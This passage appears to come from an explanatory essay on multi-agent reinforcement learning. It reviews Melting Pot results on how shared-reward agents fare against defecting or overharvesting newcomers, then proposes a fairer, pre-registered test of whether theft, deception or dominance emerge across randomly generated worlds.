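Agents that cooperate in training may do so only because the agents around them cooperate. Melting Pot tests this by placing trained agents in familiar environments with unfamiliar agents, without letting them learn further. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) gives compatibility with humans as one reason for this approach, since agents that adapt too closely to one another may fail with anyone else.

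For the original version, Leibo and colleagues trained agents with three algorithms. In the selfish version of each, agents learned from their own reward, and in the other they learned from the average reward of the group. The ranges below cover the three algorithms and give the average reward of the trained agents, leaving out the newcomers:

| World and companions | Own reward | Shared reward |
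|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, eight familiar agents | 7.1 to 7.3 | 18.6 to 22.8 |
| Two of the eight are defectors | 7.0 to 7.4 | 6.2 to 6.6 |
| Open orchard, 16 familiar agents | 16.1 to 16.3 | 51.2 to 65.7 |
| Two of the 16 are aggressive overharvesters | 16.1 to 16.2 | 16.4 to 24.5 |
| Six of the 16 are aggressive overharvesters | 15.9 to 16.7 | 5.5 to 13.4 |
| Clean Up, seven familiar agents | 0 | 36.9 to 188.6 |
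| Three of the seven never clean | 0 | 3.5 to 28.4 |

Sharing the reward helped agents greatly when they played with familiar companions. Selfish agents in the open orchard did worse than agents that moved at random, which collected 30.0 each. But two defectors were enough to eliminate the benefit of sharing in the prisoner's dilemma. In the orchard, two newcomers removed most of it, and six left cooperative agents worse off than selfish ones. Cooperative agents stayed ahead only in Clean Up, where they still lost between 74 and 91 per cent of their reward.

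Leibo and colleagues explain that agents trained with a shared reward never meet agents that exploit them, so they do not learn how to respond. They conclude that agents need to switch between selfish and cooperative behaviour depending on which agents they meet. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) has the same goal of producing an agent that stops cooperating once it has evidence that its partner is uncooperative.

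These results do not show that selfish newcomers would arise by themselves, because the Melting Pot researchers trained the newcomers to behave in particular ways and rejected those that didn't. The agents being tested were also at a disadvantage because they could not learn during the test, unlike the team of agents that recovered from false messages once it could adapt. Each figure comes from one training run, so the ranges show differences between algorithms but not how much the results would vary if the same algorithm were trained again.

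Even among familiar agents, selfish ones sometimes did better than those that shared rewards. In an orchard divided into rooms that one agent could defend, selfish agents collected between 50.6 and 99.4 each, compared with 16.8 to 27.6 for agents with a shared reward. An agent that controls a room benefits from leaving apples to regrow, like the armed agent that held a territory. When everyone shares the reward, an agent earns something whatever it does, which makes it hard to learn which of its actions helped.

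### A fairer test

A fairer test would start with many worlds that nobody had chosen with theft, deception or dominance in mind. A program could generate them by varying how much food there is, how fast it regrows, whether agents can carry it, how many agents there are, what they can see, and what happens when they collide. Agents would have only general actions, such as moving, pushing, picking things up and putting them down.

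Most randomly sampled worlds would probably be too dull to support any social behaviour. Johanson and colleagues give the example of an empty room, where nothing interesting would happen however clever the agents were. Researchers could keep only worlds in which a single agent learns to collect much more food than it would by moving at random. This rule would exclude empty rooms without favouring harmful behaviour. They could also make food scarce in half of the remaining worlds and plentiful in the other half, since the generic reading predicts a difference between the two.

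Researchers would have to decide how to measure each trait before training began. Theft, for example, could mean that one agent eats food that another has gathered and gives nothing back within 50 steps. For deception, they would need to show that a signal changed what another agent did and that the sender gained from the change. For dominance, they could reuse the threshold from Chicken Coop. They should also count how often random agents meet each definition, since an agent moving at random will sometimes take another's food.

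Researchers should train agents with several algorithms in every world, because agents may miss a rewarding behaviour that is hard to discover. Johanson and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that already happens occasionally, and a long sequence of unfamiliar actions hardly ever happens by chance. With nine possible actions, as in the Trading Game, an agent acting at random has about a 1 in 59,000 chance of producing a particular sequence of five. When no theft appears, the researchers should therefore check whether it would have increased an agent's reward, perhaps by training one agent to exploit the others, as the Melting Pot team did to estimate the highest possible scores.

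Finally, the researchers would report every world and every run, including those where no harmful behaviour appeared. They should count each world, rather than each run, as one piece of evidence, since five runs under the same rules are closely related. If theft appeared in 30 of 100 sampled worlds, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true frequency would be about 21 to 40 per cent. If it appeared in none, the true frequency would probably be below about 3 per cent. Either result would apply only to the kinds of world the generator can produce, so other groups should write their own generators.

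The main obstacle is computing time. Training each of three algorithms five times in each of a hundred worlds would require 1,500 runs. At up to four days per run, as in the Trading Game, that could take 6,000 machine-days, although newer software such as SocialJax runs simple worlds much faster.
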